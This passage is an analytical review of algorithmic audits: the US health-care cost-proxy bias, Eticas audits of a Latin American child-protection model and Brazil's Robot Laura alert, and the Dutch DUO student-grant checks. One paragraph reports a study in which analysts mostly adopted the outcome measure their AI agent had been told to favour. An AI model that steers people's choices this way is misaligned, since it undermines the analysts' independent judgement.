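The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of automatically selected patients who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. Several later accounts mistakenly attribute this increase to a change of target. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, say it would come from replacing cost with a closer measure of need, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it would come from relabelling the target. The mistake is easy to make because the original paper's abstract gives the two percentages without the method.

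The 46.5% figure comes from simulated swaps of patients, not from a new model. Obermeyer and colleagues compared a white patient above the 97th percentile with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next two patients were equally ill. NIHCM's *Research Insights*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, describes the procedure correctly.

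The exchange measures the size of the disparity, but it doesn't predict the results of a better model. It uses illness recorded in the year after the score, which isn't available when patients are chosen. It also moves places in only one direction, because a very sick white patient below the threshold never replaces a healthier patient above it. This probably explains much of the difference between the 46.5% and the results of retraining.

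For the retraining experiment, the researchers built three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. These are the results for the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
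|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, from 14.1% to 26.7%, though this was still far below 46.5%. The starting point is lower than the commercial model's 17.7% because the new cost model was trained on this hospital's patients, while the commercial model was trained on a national sample. The group selected by chronic conditions accounted for about 40% more of the chronic illness but about a quarter less of the total cost, so the new target is less useful for finding expensive patients.

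Doctors saw information about each patient beyond the score, but they corrected very little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen patients at random from those with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had instead chosen those with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

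### Work on target choice since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper describes plans to include such improvements in a later version of the product, but it doesn't report that any hospital had begun using an improved version.

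In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a metric called AEquity to make bad targets easier to detect. It estimates how much data a model needs to learn the patterns in each group. If a model needs more data for Black patients labeled "high-risk" than for white patients with the same label, the label may be describing different kinds of people in the two groups.

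They tested it on the three targets from the 2019 study with a sample of 1,024 patients. When total cost defined high risk, the two groups differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. The groups did not differ significantly when chronic conditions defined high risk.

A developer could therefore use AEquity to spot a problem early and cheaply. But it measures whether Black and white patients with the same label resemble each other, not whether the label represents need. It can also compare only targets that someone has already recorded.

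Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a more general test. The auditor names some acceptable outcomes and one unacceptable outcome, recalibrates the score separately for each, and checks whether it predicts the acceptable ones reliably better than the unacceptable one. In one example, a model used test scores and college grades to predict who would do well in their first year of law school. The model failed the test when race was the unacceptable outcome, and so did a version trained to remove information about race.

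The race result is less reliable than it looks. In these data, 93% of students are white, while half have first-year grades above the median. Without any information about individual students, always predicting a 93% chance of being white gives an average log loss, the error measure used here, of 0.25, while the best possible loss for grades is 0.69. A model with no information about race could therefore fail the test simply because race is unevenly distributed in the data. Recalibration doesn't fix this. The original model's AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. It is 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

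An auditor could avoid the difficulty by testing whether the health-care score predicts the top 3% by illness better than the top 3% by cost. But the auditor would need to have the health data and already suspect cost. Coston says the test can't show that a proxy is good, and that passing it doesn't make a model fair or ready to use.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a way to study the trade-off between accuracy and fairness when the two are measured by different outcomes. For example, a health system could judge accuracy by cost and fairness by chronic illness, and see how much accuracy it must give up for fairness, or vice versa.

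Language models may also be taking over the choice of target, as analysts increasingly ask them to write prediction code. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related problem. Suppose a hospital wants to predict who will become seriously ill without extra care. Some patients in its records did well because they received that care, so a model trained on everyone will wrongly rate them as low-risk. One remedy is to train only on patients who didn't receive the care, as long as the records contain enough similar patients and cover why some received it.

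When the prompt gave no hint, none of the six older models' health-care code addressed this problem, and only 2% of the five newer models' code did. In 40% of the newer models' health-care answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code didn't address it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the code was suitable. Zhang and Coston didn't test whether language models can identify a poor proxy such as cost. They cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour, so an analyst may not catch the mistake.

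### Who sets the goal

Ragnedda and Ruiu take the health-care score as evidence that auditors start too late. An institution chooses an objective, developers turn it into a target, and the auditor then checks how well and how evenly the model predicts that target. A good result can make a political choice look like a technical finding, which they call "bias laundering". They propose adding a "power test" with four questions:

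- Who defined the problem, what alternatives did they consider, and why do the proxies represent the social goal?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts, and can the institution switch supplier or shut the system down?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors and the extra work?
- Who can contest a decision, and can the people affected influence the objective before deployment?

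The argument draws on *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Computer scientists learn to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and leaving out everything else. Selbst and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the subject is fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of the software they use.

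"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five traps, including the framing trap, in which the analyst leaves out part of the system that determines the result. A bail score's guarantee of equal treatment, for example, fails if judges follow the score for some defendants and overrule it for others. Obermeyer and colleagues avoided this trap by checking whom the doctors enrolled.

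The portability trap is moving a tool into a setting with different needs, such as from hiring to criminal justice. The formalism trap is reducing fairness to a formula, although people settle its meaning through courts, politics and argument. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the institution around it. For example, a judge who sees a score for dangerousness at sentencing may give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score. The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be technology, without asking whether to build it.

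Selbst and colleagues also ask whose definition of the problem prevails. Researchers and companies can shape the definition of fairness, while the people a system scores usually have little say. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) traces the health-care score's racial disparity to an earlier choice between reducing costs and widening access to care. A hospital manager and a patient with untreated diabetes might well make that choice differently.

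The case also shows why a right to correct one's data would not be enough. A Black patient who missed out on the programme could ask to see their file and find that every entry in it was accurate. They would have to challenge the use of cost in place of need, and to do that they would need figures for thousands of other patients.

One objection to a power test is that its questions are hard to turn into repeatable measurements. Two auditors with the same records will calculate the same impact ratio, but they may disagree about whether saving money is a legitimate aim for a care programme. Selbst and colleagues concede that their approach can't provide "definitive solutions". The narrower task of measuring bias isn't settled either, since *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) found no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking deployed health models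 for it.

A company could also answer the questions well and still keep a bad target. The manufacturer had respectable reasons for predicting cost: the data were available, the programme was meant to save money, and the rest of the industry did the same. An auditor might have accepted these reasons, although Ragnedda and Ruiu think that asking about proxies would have made it impossible to treat cost as a minor modelling choice. The gap in chronic illness between patients with the same score is much harder to explain away.

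Parts of the power test are nonetheless easy to repeat. An auditor can check whether a contract allows independent testing, count the appeals, and time how long corrections take. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a standard question about whether a model's target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. To answer it, the researchers who studied this score had to link the claims of nearly 50,000 patients to their diagnoses and laboratory results.

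## A child-risk score and a hospital alert in Latin America

The developers of the US health-care score predicted cost because cost data was easy to obtain. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the developers of a national child-protection model in Latin America also chose a convenient target. The paper describes how the auditing company Eticas examined that model and Robot Laura, a Brazilian hospital alert. The auditors had broad access to data for the child-protection model, but their report is unpublished. They had only a small file from one hospital for Robot Laura, but that report is public, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

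### A target chosen because it was predictable

Eticas audited the child-protection model in 2019 and 2020 for the ministry in charge of family policy. The international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are bound by confidentiality and name neither the institution nor the country.

The model scores 3.9 million children. It uses 280 variables about the child, parents, siblings, household and surroundings, drawn from seven government sources, including the census, school records, criminal records and the child protection agency's own files. Every month it produces priority lists for local childhood offices in pilot municipalities and suggests alerts for children at or above the 95th percentile of estimated risk.

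The lists are supposed to identify children whose rights are at risk. No register records that directly, so the developers needed a substitute. They chose entry into a protection programme that separates the child from the family, because the model could predict it better than the other four candidates. But many children suffer severe violations without entering such a programme. The agency may lack places, a judge may decide against separation, or the case may never reach the agency.

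The score therefore measures how closely a child resembles those the agency has previously separated from their families. Suppose two children suffer the same abuse, but a teacher reports only one of them, and the agency separates that child from their family. The reported child gets a positive label and the other a negative one, so the model learns to give low scores to children like the unreported one. Picking the most predictable target also makes the model look better, since administrative records often predict administrators' next decisions well.

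### Why an AUC of 0.94 misleads

The model's reported AUC was 0.94, so it ranks a child who entered the separation programme above one who didn't 94% of the time. But only about 3 in 1,000 children enter the programme, or 300 in 100,000. Even with an AUC this high, an average of 6% of the other 99,700 score higher than a child who enters. That is about 6,000 children, twenty times the number the model is meant to find.

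At the threshold that triggers alerts, the auditors found a detection rate (another name for the true positive rate) of 73%. The model therefore finds 219 of the 300 children and misses 81. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't say what share of alerts is correct. It can be estimated by assuming that the 73% holds when the model flags exactly 5% of children:

| Per 100,000 children | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
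|---|---|---|---|
| Entered the programme | 219 | 81 | 300 |
| Did not enter | 4,781 | 94,919 | 99,700 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

On this assumption, 219 of 5,000 alerts are correct, or about 4%. The assumption is plausible because, if the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.94 would give a detection rate of about 70% at this threshold.

A random choice of 5,000 children would include only 15 of the 300, so the model does almost 15 times better than chance despite the low share. Even a perfect model would be right only 6% of the time if it had to flag 5,000 children to find 300.

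Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how selective a flag must be when an outcome is rare. For at least half of all flags to be correct, a model needs

true positive rate ÷ false positive rate ≥ (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

With a base rate of 3 in 1,000, the right side is 332. The left side, using the table above, is about 15. Pollanen studies violent reoffending before trial, where the left side is only about 2 to 6 for existing tools. The child-protection model is stronger than those tools, but the event it predicts is also much rarer.

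Galdon Clavell and Magaard are not quite right that the rarity of the event inflates the AUC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, reject this common criticism because the AUC measures only ranking, which rarity doesn't distort. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which, with the same classifier, threshold and AUC, 94 of 100 alerts are correct when half of all cases are positive, but fewer than 48 of 100 are correct when 5% of cases are positive.

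A caseworker who hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" may mistake its AUC for the accuracy of its alerts and stop worrying about a child it hasn't flagged. Ordinary accuracy would be no better a guide, because a model that never flagged anyone would be 99.7% accurate. Eticas recommended telling caseworkers the detection rate instead of the AUC. This would warn them about the 81 missed children but not about the 4,781 flagged children who don't enter the programme, so caseworkers need both figures.

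Having 22 such alerts for every correct one may be acceptable if the office responds by offering help that the family can refuse, but much less so if it opens an investigation. Some of those 22 children may also need help, since many violations never lead to separation. In other cases, an alert may bring support that prevents a separation.

### Who received high scores

Eticas used the Aequitas toolkit on the test data to compare how often the model predicted high risk for different groups. Each ratio divides one group's rate by that of a comparison group:

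| Group | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Children aged 0 to 3 | 0.77 |
| Children aged 14 to 17 | 1.8 |
| National citizens, compared with foreign children | 1.62 |
| Non-indigenous children, compared with indigenous children | 0.78 |
| Children with information about the mother on file | 2.2 |
| Children with information about the father on file | 0.35 |
| Children with a relative who had been through the agency | almost 9 |

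Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report how many children in each group entered the programme, or how often the model was wrong about each group. Without those figures, the ratios show who receives high scores but not whether the scores are too high, since teenagers may actually enter the programme more often than toddlers.

The figures for parents partly reflect what the developers chose to measure. The model has 40 variables about mothers and only 15 about fathers, and Eticas recommended rebalancing them. The ratio for relatives may reflect a real risk within families, but the model can also create a feedback loop. Once the agency has dealt with one child, the model is more likely to flag that child's siblings, and the agency then looks more closely at the whole family.

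Scores were also higher where parents had less education and municipal incomes were lower. When the government announced the system, Eticas warned that it would act as a poverty detector. Poverty can put children at risk, but poor families may also have more contact with public services, which leaves more records. Pollanen uses a simplified model of policing to show that alerts about a group are less reliable when its harmless members have more recorded "risk factors", even if true risk is equal across groups.

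The same could happen with families. Suppose two groups of 10,000 children each include 30 who will enter the programme, and the model detects 22 of them in each group. If extra records lead to 600 false alerts in the poorer group and 300 in the other, about 3.5% of the poorer group's alerts are correct, compared with about 7% of the other group's.

### Indigenous and migrant children

The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, yet indigenous children received high scores more often than other children. This can happen when other variables are correlated with indigenous status. Suppose a model uses only municipal income and flags 8% of children in poor municipalities and 4% elsewhere. If half of indigenous children live in poor municipalities, compared with a fifth of other children, the model will flag 6% of indigenous children and 4.8% of the others. Dividing the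 second rate by the first gives 0.8, close to the ratio that Eticas measured.

Removing a protected attribute stops the model from giving different scores to two children who differ only in that attribute, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard go a little too far in concluding that removal achieves only "more confusion or opacity". But it doesn't remove the disparity between groups, and it prevents anyone from monitoring that disparity through the model's own variables. Eticas recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only.

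Many migrant children have no national identification number, so the registers probably under-represent them. Linking seven sources is hard without one, and a migrant child may have only a few entries or none. A child with few entries can get a low score because the agencies know little about them, and a child with none gets no score. This is an access barrier if families get help through the alerts.

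The ratio of 1.62 reflects only the first of these effects. It means foreign children in the test data received high scores at 0.62 times the rate of citizens. If the registers covered every citizen but only half of the foreign children in the country, the figure for all foreign children would be 0.31. The three-dataset method would find such a gap by comparing the file with a reference population, but only if the population count doesn't come from registers that miss the same children. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say auditors have to estimate the missing population independently.

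These findings also leave unclear whether a high or a low score is a disadvantage. The auditors treat the low scores of migrant children as a failure to reach them, but the high scores of indigenous children as a sign of bias. Both readings can be correct, because an alert may bring a family support or unwelcome scrutiny. An auditor would need to know what the local offices did after each alert to tell which it brought, and the paper doesn't include that data.

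### Children the model had never seen

The developers excluded children aged 16 and 17, and children with no parental information, from the training and test data. But the system still scores these children every month. If the 3.9 million children are spread evenly from birth to 17, more than 400,000 of them are 16 or 17. A deployed model will usually score any record in the right format, even one unlike anything in its training data, unless someone deliberately blocks it.

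Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't explain the exclusion. One possible reason is that the developers wanted to follow each child for a year or two, and these teenagers would have turned 18 in the meantime. Whatever the reason, the AUC of 0.94 and the detection rate of 73% don't apply to them. The model may simply extend the pattern it learned from younger children, whose scores rose with age, but nobody has tested whether that pattern continues. (If the exclusion was complete, the ratio of 1.8 for ages 14 to 17 must come from 14- and 15-year-olds alone.)

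Eticas found a related problem with rare variables that strongly affect the score. The records show substance abuse for 0.3% of mothers and mental disability for almost none. In a file of 3.9 million, 0.3% is nearly 12,000 children, which may be enough for a rough estimate. But a variable that is almost always zero provides very little data for estimating its effect. Eticas recommended removing such variables and reserving some places for these children under explicit rules.

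### Robot Laura's alerts

Robot Laura had fewer gaps of this kind, at least in the data that Eticas saw. The system warns staff when a hospital patient is likely to deteriorate, and by 2021 it had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits at 40 Brazilian hospitals and clinics. Its model uses five sets of vital signs from a 24-hour period and the patient's sex, age, room, ward and length of stay. Each hospital's medical team chooses the score above which a patient counts as high-risk.

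The full audit is in the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura Auditoria algorítmica* (2021). The developer gave Eticas 2,874 patient records from 2020, all from one hospital in southern Brazil. Each record contained seven items: sex, age, ward, score, threshold, prediction and whether the patient died. After removing seven patients under 18, the auditors had these results:

| Group | Patients | Deaths | Flagged | Flagged and died | Deaths missed |
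|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 28 | 11 (39.3% of flags) | 1 (8.3% of deaths) |
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 28 | 19 (67.9%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 114 | 48 (42.1%) | 4 (7.7%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 102 | 58 (56.9%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Women 60+ | 698 | 122 | 256 | 116 (45.3%) | 6 (4.9%) |
| Men 60+ | 807 | 155 | 290 | 146 (50.3%) | 9 (5.8%) |

Robot Laura flagged 31.2% of men and 26.2% of women, while 17.4% of all men and 12.3% of all women died, so it flagged about twice as many patients as died. The audit calls this over-prediction and suggests that it was deliberate, because a lower threshold misses fewer deaths. The threshold was a score of 0.069, which would be a 7% risk of death if the scores were accurate, so a flag at that level means that the patient should be checked rather than that they are expected to die.

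Robot Laura's hospital alerts were correct much more often than the child-protection model's because the outcome it predicted was more common, not because it was better at telling cases apart. It flagged 398 of the 421 patients who died and 420 of the 2,446 who survived. Its true positive rate was therefore about 5.5 times its false positive rate, compared with about 15 times for the child-protection model. But 15% of the hospital's patients died, so 49% of its alerts were correct.

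The AUCs don't reflect this difference. In Kobylarz, Barletta and colleagues (2020), *A Machine Learning Early Warning System*, Laura's own staff compared six machine-learning methods on 121,089 hospital stays, and the best had an AUC of 0.96. Eticas may have audited a different version. But this AUC is close to the child-protection model's 0.94, while the two systems' shares of correct alerts were 49% and about 4%.

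### Women aged 18 to 39

The audit's best-known finding is that Robot Laura underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39, and the audit recommends warning hospital staff about this. The evidence is two ratios comparing these women with men aged 60 or over. The women's share of correct flags was 0.78 times the men's, and their share of missed deaths was 1.43 times the men's. The auditors wanted both ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

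Twelve of the young women died, and the system missed one. If it had caught her, the missed-death ratio would have been zero. With so few deaths, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 40%. Women aged 40 to 59 also had a higher miss rate than men of the same age. This may indicate a real problem, but the comparison is based on only four missed deaths among the women and two among the men.

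The other ratio supports the opposite conclusion from the audit's. If few flags are correct, many are false alarms, which suggests that the system overestimates risk. The system flagged 2.3 times as many young women as died, the highest figure for any group in the table, compared with 1.4 times for young men. The audit's calibration curves also show that the scores overstate the risk of death for both sexes.

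Among young men, 68% of the system's flags were correct, compared with 39% among young women, mostly because fewer of the women died (5.5%, compared with 14% of the men). The system wrongly flagged 7.3% of the men who survived and 8.3% of the women who survived. If its error rates had been the same for women as for men, still only about 43% of its flags for women would have been correct.

A more accurate warning would be that alerts about young women are more often false alarms, and that there is too little evidence to tell whether the system misses more of their deaths. Galdon Clavell and Magaard nonetheless repeated the original conclusion in 2026.

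The audit also recommends better calibration around the threshold, but Pollanen's analysis shows that if developers rescale all the scores without changing the patients' order, and move the threshold to match, the system will flag the same patients. To change who gets an alert, they would have to move the threshold to a different point in the ranking, adjust the scores separately for some patients, or find more informative data.

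### What the hospital file could not show

The auditors knew that the developer had trained the general model on about 121,000 hospital stays from 2016 to 2019, at six hospitals in three Brazilian states. But the file they analysed contained only the 2020 patients, so they couldn't count the young women in the training data or check whether the model had learned from enough of them. They also couldn't compare the two groups' vital signs, even though only the 2020 records date from the pandemic.

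The file had no information on race, income or home region, so the auditors could compare patients only by sex and age. Their report describes large regional differences in poverty and uneven access to public hospitals, but they had no population data to test whether these affected the results. The file also did not include people who never reached a hospital.

The outcome is also hard to interpret. Suppose the system flags a patient, a nurse responds, and the patient survives. The audit counts that as a false alarm, although the alert may have saved the patient's life. Some of the over-prediction could therefore come from alerts that worked. If staff responded faster to one sex than the other, the share of correct flags would differ between the sexes for that reason too. The auditors would have needed records of what staff did after each alert to check this.

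The audit report summarises Kalil and colleagues' earlier study of 60 patients at a private hospital in Curitiba. After the hospital installed Robot Laura, the average time before patients received attention fell from 305 to 280 minutes, but the time before an antibiotic prescription didn't change significantly. A before-and-after comparison this small can't show that the system caused the improvement.

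### One published report and one unreleased

The Robot Laura report includes the raw counts, so readers can see that the warning about young women rests largely on one death. Outsiders can't check the child-protection audit this way. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are summarising their own organisation's work, and the full report has not been released since Eticas delivered it in March 2020. The figures are specific, and some are unflattering to a client, which makes them more credible. But the summary leaves out the group sizes, each group's error rates and the comparison of the five possible targets. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also don't know whether the ministry adopted any recommendations, and only assume that the system is still running.

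Neither audit was fully independent. The paper's text describes both as second-party audits, which a system's owner or funder commissions, but its summary table lists the Robot Laura audit as third-party, meaning independent of the owner and funder. According to the Inter-American Development Bank, the company behind Robot Laura was already a partner in the bank's AI programme and volunteered for the audit, which it might not have done if it had expected embarrassing results.

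Few such audits exist to compare them with. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published second-party and third-party audits and assessments of deployed systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade, or ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. In Latin America alone, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms. The count depends on what Galdon Clavell and Magaard could find and chose to include, but even if they missed half of the audits, there would be fewer than forty.

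Auditors have had mixed success without the cooperation of a system's owner. In Argentina, a University of Buenos Aires laboratory used the published method of a system for predicting teenage pregnancy to reconstruct it, and found contaminated training data and a biased database. In the Indian state of Telangana, Amnesty International couldn't complete an audit of a welfare system because it was denied access.

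Eticas completed a third audit in the region, of a national system that matches job seekers to vacancies, and that report is also unreleased. If owners who can withhold reports mostly publish the reassuring ones, as some New York employers appear to have done, the public record will make AI systems look fairer than they are.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite a similar problem in medicine. The share of large publicly funded heart trials that reported a benefit fell from 57% to 8% after researchers had to register trials in advance. Other changes in research may have contributed to the fall.

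They want funders to require independent evaluation as a condition of funding and to guarantee publication by contract before anyone knows the results. Eticas sells such evaluations, so it would benefit from the requirement, but guaranteed publication would also expose its own work to more criticism.

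## Dutch student-grant checks and national population statistics

The Dutch government has published the audits of its student-grant checks and the population figures behind those audits, so anyone can recalculate the results. DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, gives a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it by registering at an address where they don't live. From 2012 to June 2023, DUO used a risk score to help decide whom to check.

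In 2023 journalists reported, citing the students' lawyers, that 367 of 376 accused students had a migration background. A list of lawyers' clients is a poor sample, but the figure led DUO to stop using the score. DUO then commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms for bias.

### From a score to a home visit

The score came from a fixed formula, with no machine learning. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) sets it out:

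risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

The education factor is 1.2 for the lower levels of vocational education (MBO 1-2), 1.1 for the higher levels (MBO 3-4), 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. The points depend on the student's age and how far the student's registered address is from the parents' address. They range from 120, for a student aged 15 to 18 who lives in the same postcode as the parents, to 5, for a student aged 25 or over who lives more than 50 kilometres away. The adjustment adds at most 30 points for some older students who moved to their current address when they were younger.

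Three students aged 21, with no adjustment, would score as follows:

| Student | Points for age and distance | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBO 1-2, 3 km from parents | 65 | 78 | High |
| University, 3 km from parents | 65 | 52 | Medium |
| MBO 1-2, 30 km from parents | 20 | 24 | Low |

A score of 80 or more is very high risk, 60 to 79 is high, 40 to 59 medium, 20 to 39 low and 1 to 19 very low. Students got a score of 0, for "unknown", if DUO couldn't calculate the distance to their parents. (The scale officially runs to 180, but no combination in the published tables gives more than 144.)

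DUO's staff then went through a list for each region, which showed each student's name. They removed couples, single parents and residents of student houses, among others, and worked roughly from the highest score down, though they could depart from that order. Their instructions told them to look for students registered near their parents, with a family that had small children, or at an address with less than 12 square metres per resident. Outside firms made the home visits, and their capacity determined how many students staff selected. If DUO concluded that a student didn't live at the address, it could reclaim the money and impose a fine.

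### Linking the records to population statistics

DUO had no data on where students or their parents were born, so PwC, a consultancy hired by the education ministry, used neighbourhoods as a substitute. In *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), PwC compared students in neighbourhoods where many residents have a migration background with students living elsewhere. Algorithm Audit rejected this approach because students may differ from their neighbours.

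Neighbourhood data can also hide much of a disparity. Suppose DUO checks 6% of students with a migration background and 1% of other students. It will then check 4% of all students in a neighbourhood where 60% have a migration background, and 2% in one where 20% do. The first neighbourhood's rate is only twice the second's, although students with a migration background are six times as likely to be checked as other students.

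Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, already knew the students' origins from its own records. The audit used them without giving the auditors anyone's personal background:

1. DUO sent Statistics Netherlands its records for chosen groups of students, including their education, age, distance from parents, risk category, selection for a check, visit result and any objection.
2. Statistics Netherlands matched these records to its own data on country of birth and origin, in a secure environment.
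3. It counted the students of each background in each group, rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten.
4. It gave the totals to DUO and Algorithm Audit on 6 May 2024 and published them two weeks later.

The data follow all grant holders through the checks for 2014 and 2019. They also cover random samples for 2014 and 2017, and students who objected to a finding of misuse for 2014, 2019, 2021 and 2022. A student has a non-European migration background if the student or a parent was born outside Europe. Grandchildren of migrants count as Dutch.

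Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports these results:

| Stage | Students, 2014 | Non-European background, 2014 | Students, 2019 | Non-European background, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 248,650 | 22.0% | 50,230 | about 39% |
| High or very high score | 42,800 | 36.0% | 14,850 | 37.7% |
| Checked | 2,810 | 63.2% | 740 | 69.1% |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | 330 | 75.8% |

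The 39% follows from the published counts of checked and unchecked students. The total numbers of checks are less certain, because the breakdown by risk category gives higher sums of 3,180 in 2014 and 940 in 2019. The extra students are probably those the investigators couldn't visit, whom Statistics Netherlands recorded under a separate outcome.

Among students who objected to a finding of misuse, the share with a non-European background was between 79% and 85% in all four years.

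### Where the disparity arose

DUO could check only grant holders, so they are the obvious reference population, and this audit avoids most of the choices that complicated the New York comparison. In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, so an audit of the score alone would have missed most of the disparity.

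In 2019 such an audit might have missed a disparity if it included students whose risk score was unknown. About 71% of those students had a non-European background, because DUO often had no address for the parents of refugees and other migrants. When they are included, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. Without the unknown scores, about 48% of students with a non-European background were in the high-risk categories, compared with 34% of all other students, according to the published counts.

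Two of the three variables, type of education and distance from parents, were proxies for migration background. In 2014, 63.3% of MBO 1-2 students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% of university students. The share was 42.1% among students living within a kilometre of their parents but not in the same postcode, and 11.1% among those more than 50 kilometres away. However, the formula gave fewer points to students aged 25 and over, who were more likely than younger students to have a non-European background. Removing age from the formula could therefore have made the disparity worse.

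The larger increase came when staff chose whom to check. Among high-risk students in 2014, staff selected those with a non-European background at 5.5 times the rate of those of Dutch origin. Of the high-risk students selected, 73.9% had a non-European background. Checking the highest scores first can't easily explain this, because 43.5% of students in the very high category had a non-European background, and random selection from that category alone would have given about the same share.

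The instructions to staff may explain part of the difference. The score already gave heavy weight to distance, and staff then had to look for short distances again. Students living in the same postcode as their parents had 3.7 times the average score but 8.3 times the average chance of a visit. Leaving out student houses and looking for crowded homes may have had a similar effect.

Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but its study did not cover the causes of the disparity at this stage. PwC found that nobody could reproduce how staff made their choices, and it also came across talk of students with "non-Dutch-sounding" surnames. In a 2024 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the MP Ergin asked what was "indirect" about the discrimination, given what officials had discussed among themselves in 2010.

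An auditor can't use group totals to separate the effect of the instructions from that of prejudice. That would require comparing students in the same home situation, and the totals don't include household size or relatives at the address. They also put everyone with roots outside Europe into one or two categories, so an auditor couldn't use them to test the IT news site Computable's report that students with a Turkish, Moroccan or Antillean background were affected most.

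### Misuse found through unequal checks

DUO checked one group much more often, so its record of misuse is a poor measure of who misuses the grant. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 students, 4% of whom misuse the grant. If DUO checks 500 students at random from the first group and 100 from the second, it will find about 20 cases in the first and 4 in the second. The first group then accounts for 83% of recorded misuse, although the true rates are equal.

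Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect and says it largely explains the high share of misuse found among students with a non-European background. Its figures only partly support this. In the example, checks find misuse equally often in both groups, but the 2014 totals imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of completed checks on students with a non-European background and 17% of those on everyone else. If DUO had checked both groups equally often and these percentages had held, students with a non-European background would have made up about half of the findings. That is well below 86%, but still more than twice their share of grant holders.

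In *Nto Brief Vervolgonderzoek CBS en Algorithm Audit naar controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024), officials at the education ministry say the higher share at this stage could be due to the magnifying-glass effect, bias during the home visits, or a higher real rate of misuse, but they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

Differences in who was selected could also contribute to the gap in success rates. About 88% of the selected students with a non-European background had a high-risk score, compared with 54% of the others. But even if checks succeeded only for students with high-risk scores, and equally often in both groups, the success rates would differ by a factor of only 1.6, compared with the actual factor of about 3.6.

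An auditor who treated DUO's findings as the truth could draw opposite conclusions from the same data about which students were treated worse. About 83% of completed checks on students without a non-European background found no misuse, compared with 40% of checks on students with one, so DUO seems to have had weaker grounds for checking the first group. But a student with a non-European background was 3.0 times as likely as a student of Dutch origin to get a visit that found no misuse. This second figure better describes the burden on innocent students.

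The findings were also DUO's own judgements. DUO upheld objections equally often for students of every origin, which suggests that it handled objections consistently but doesn't show that the original findings were right. Objections were also unlikely to uncover a problem with the selection. PwC found only two cases in eleven years that raised profiling or how DUO chose students.

DUO had also checked some students at random, which avoids the distortion. It found misuse among 3.6% of 387 students in 2014 and 3.8% of 293 in 2017, or about 14 and 11 people. If the 2014 sample resembled the population, it included about 85 students with a non-European background. At the average rate, only about three of them would be misusing the grant, too few to estimate a separate rate for that group.

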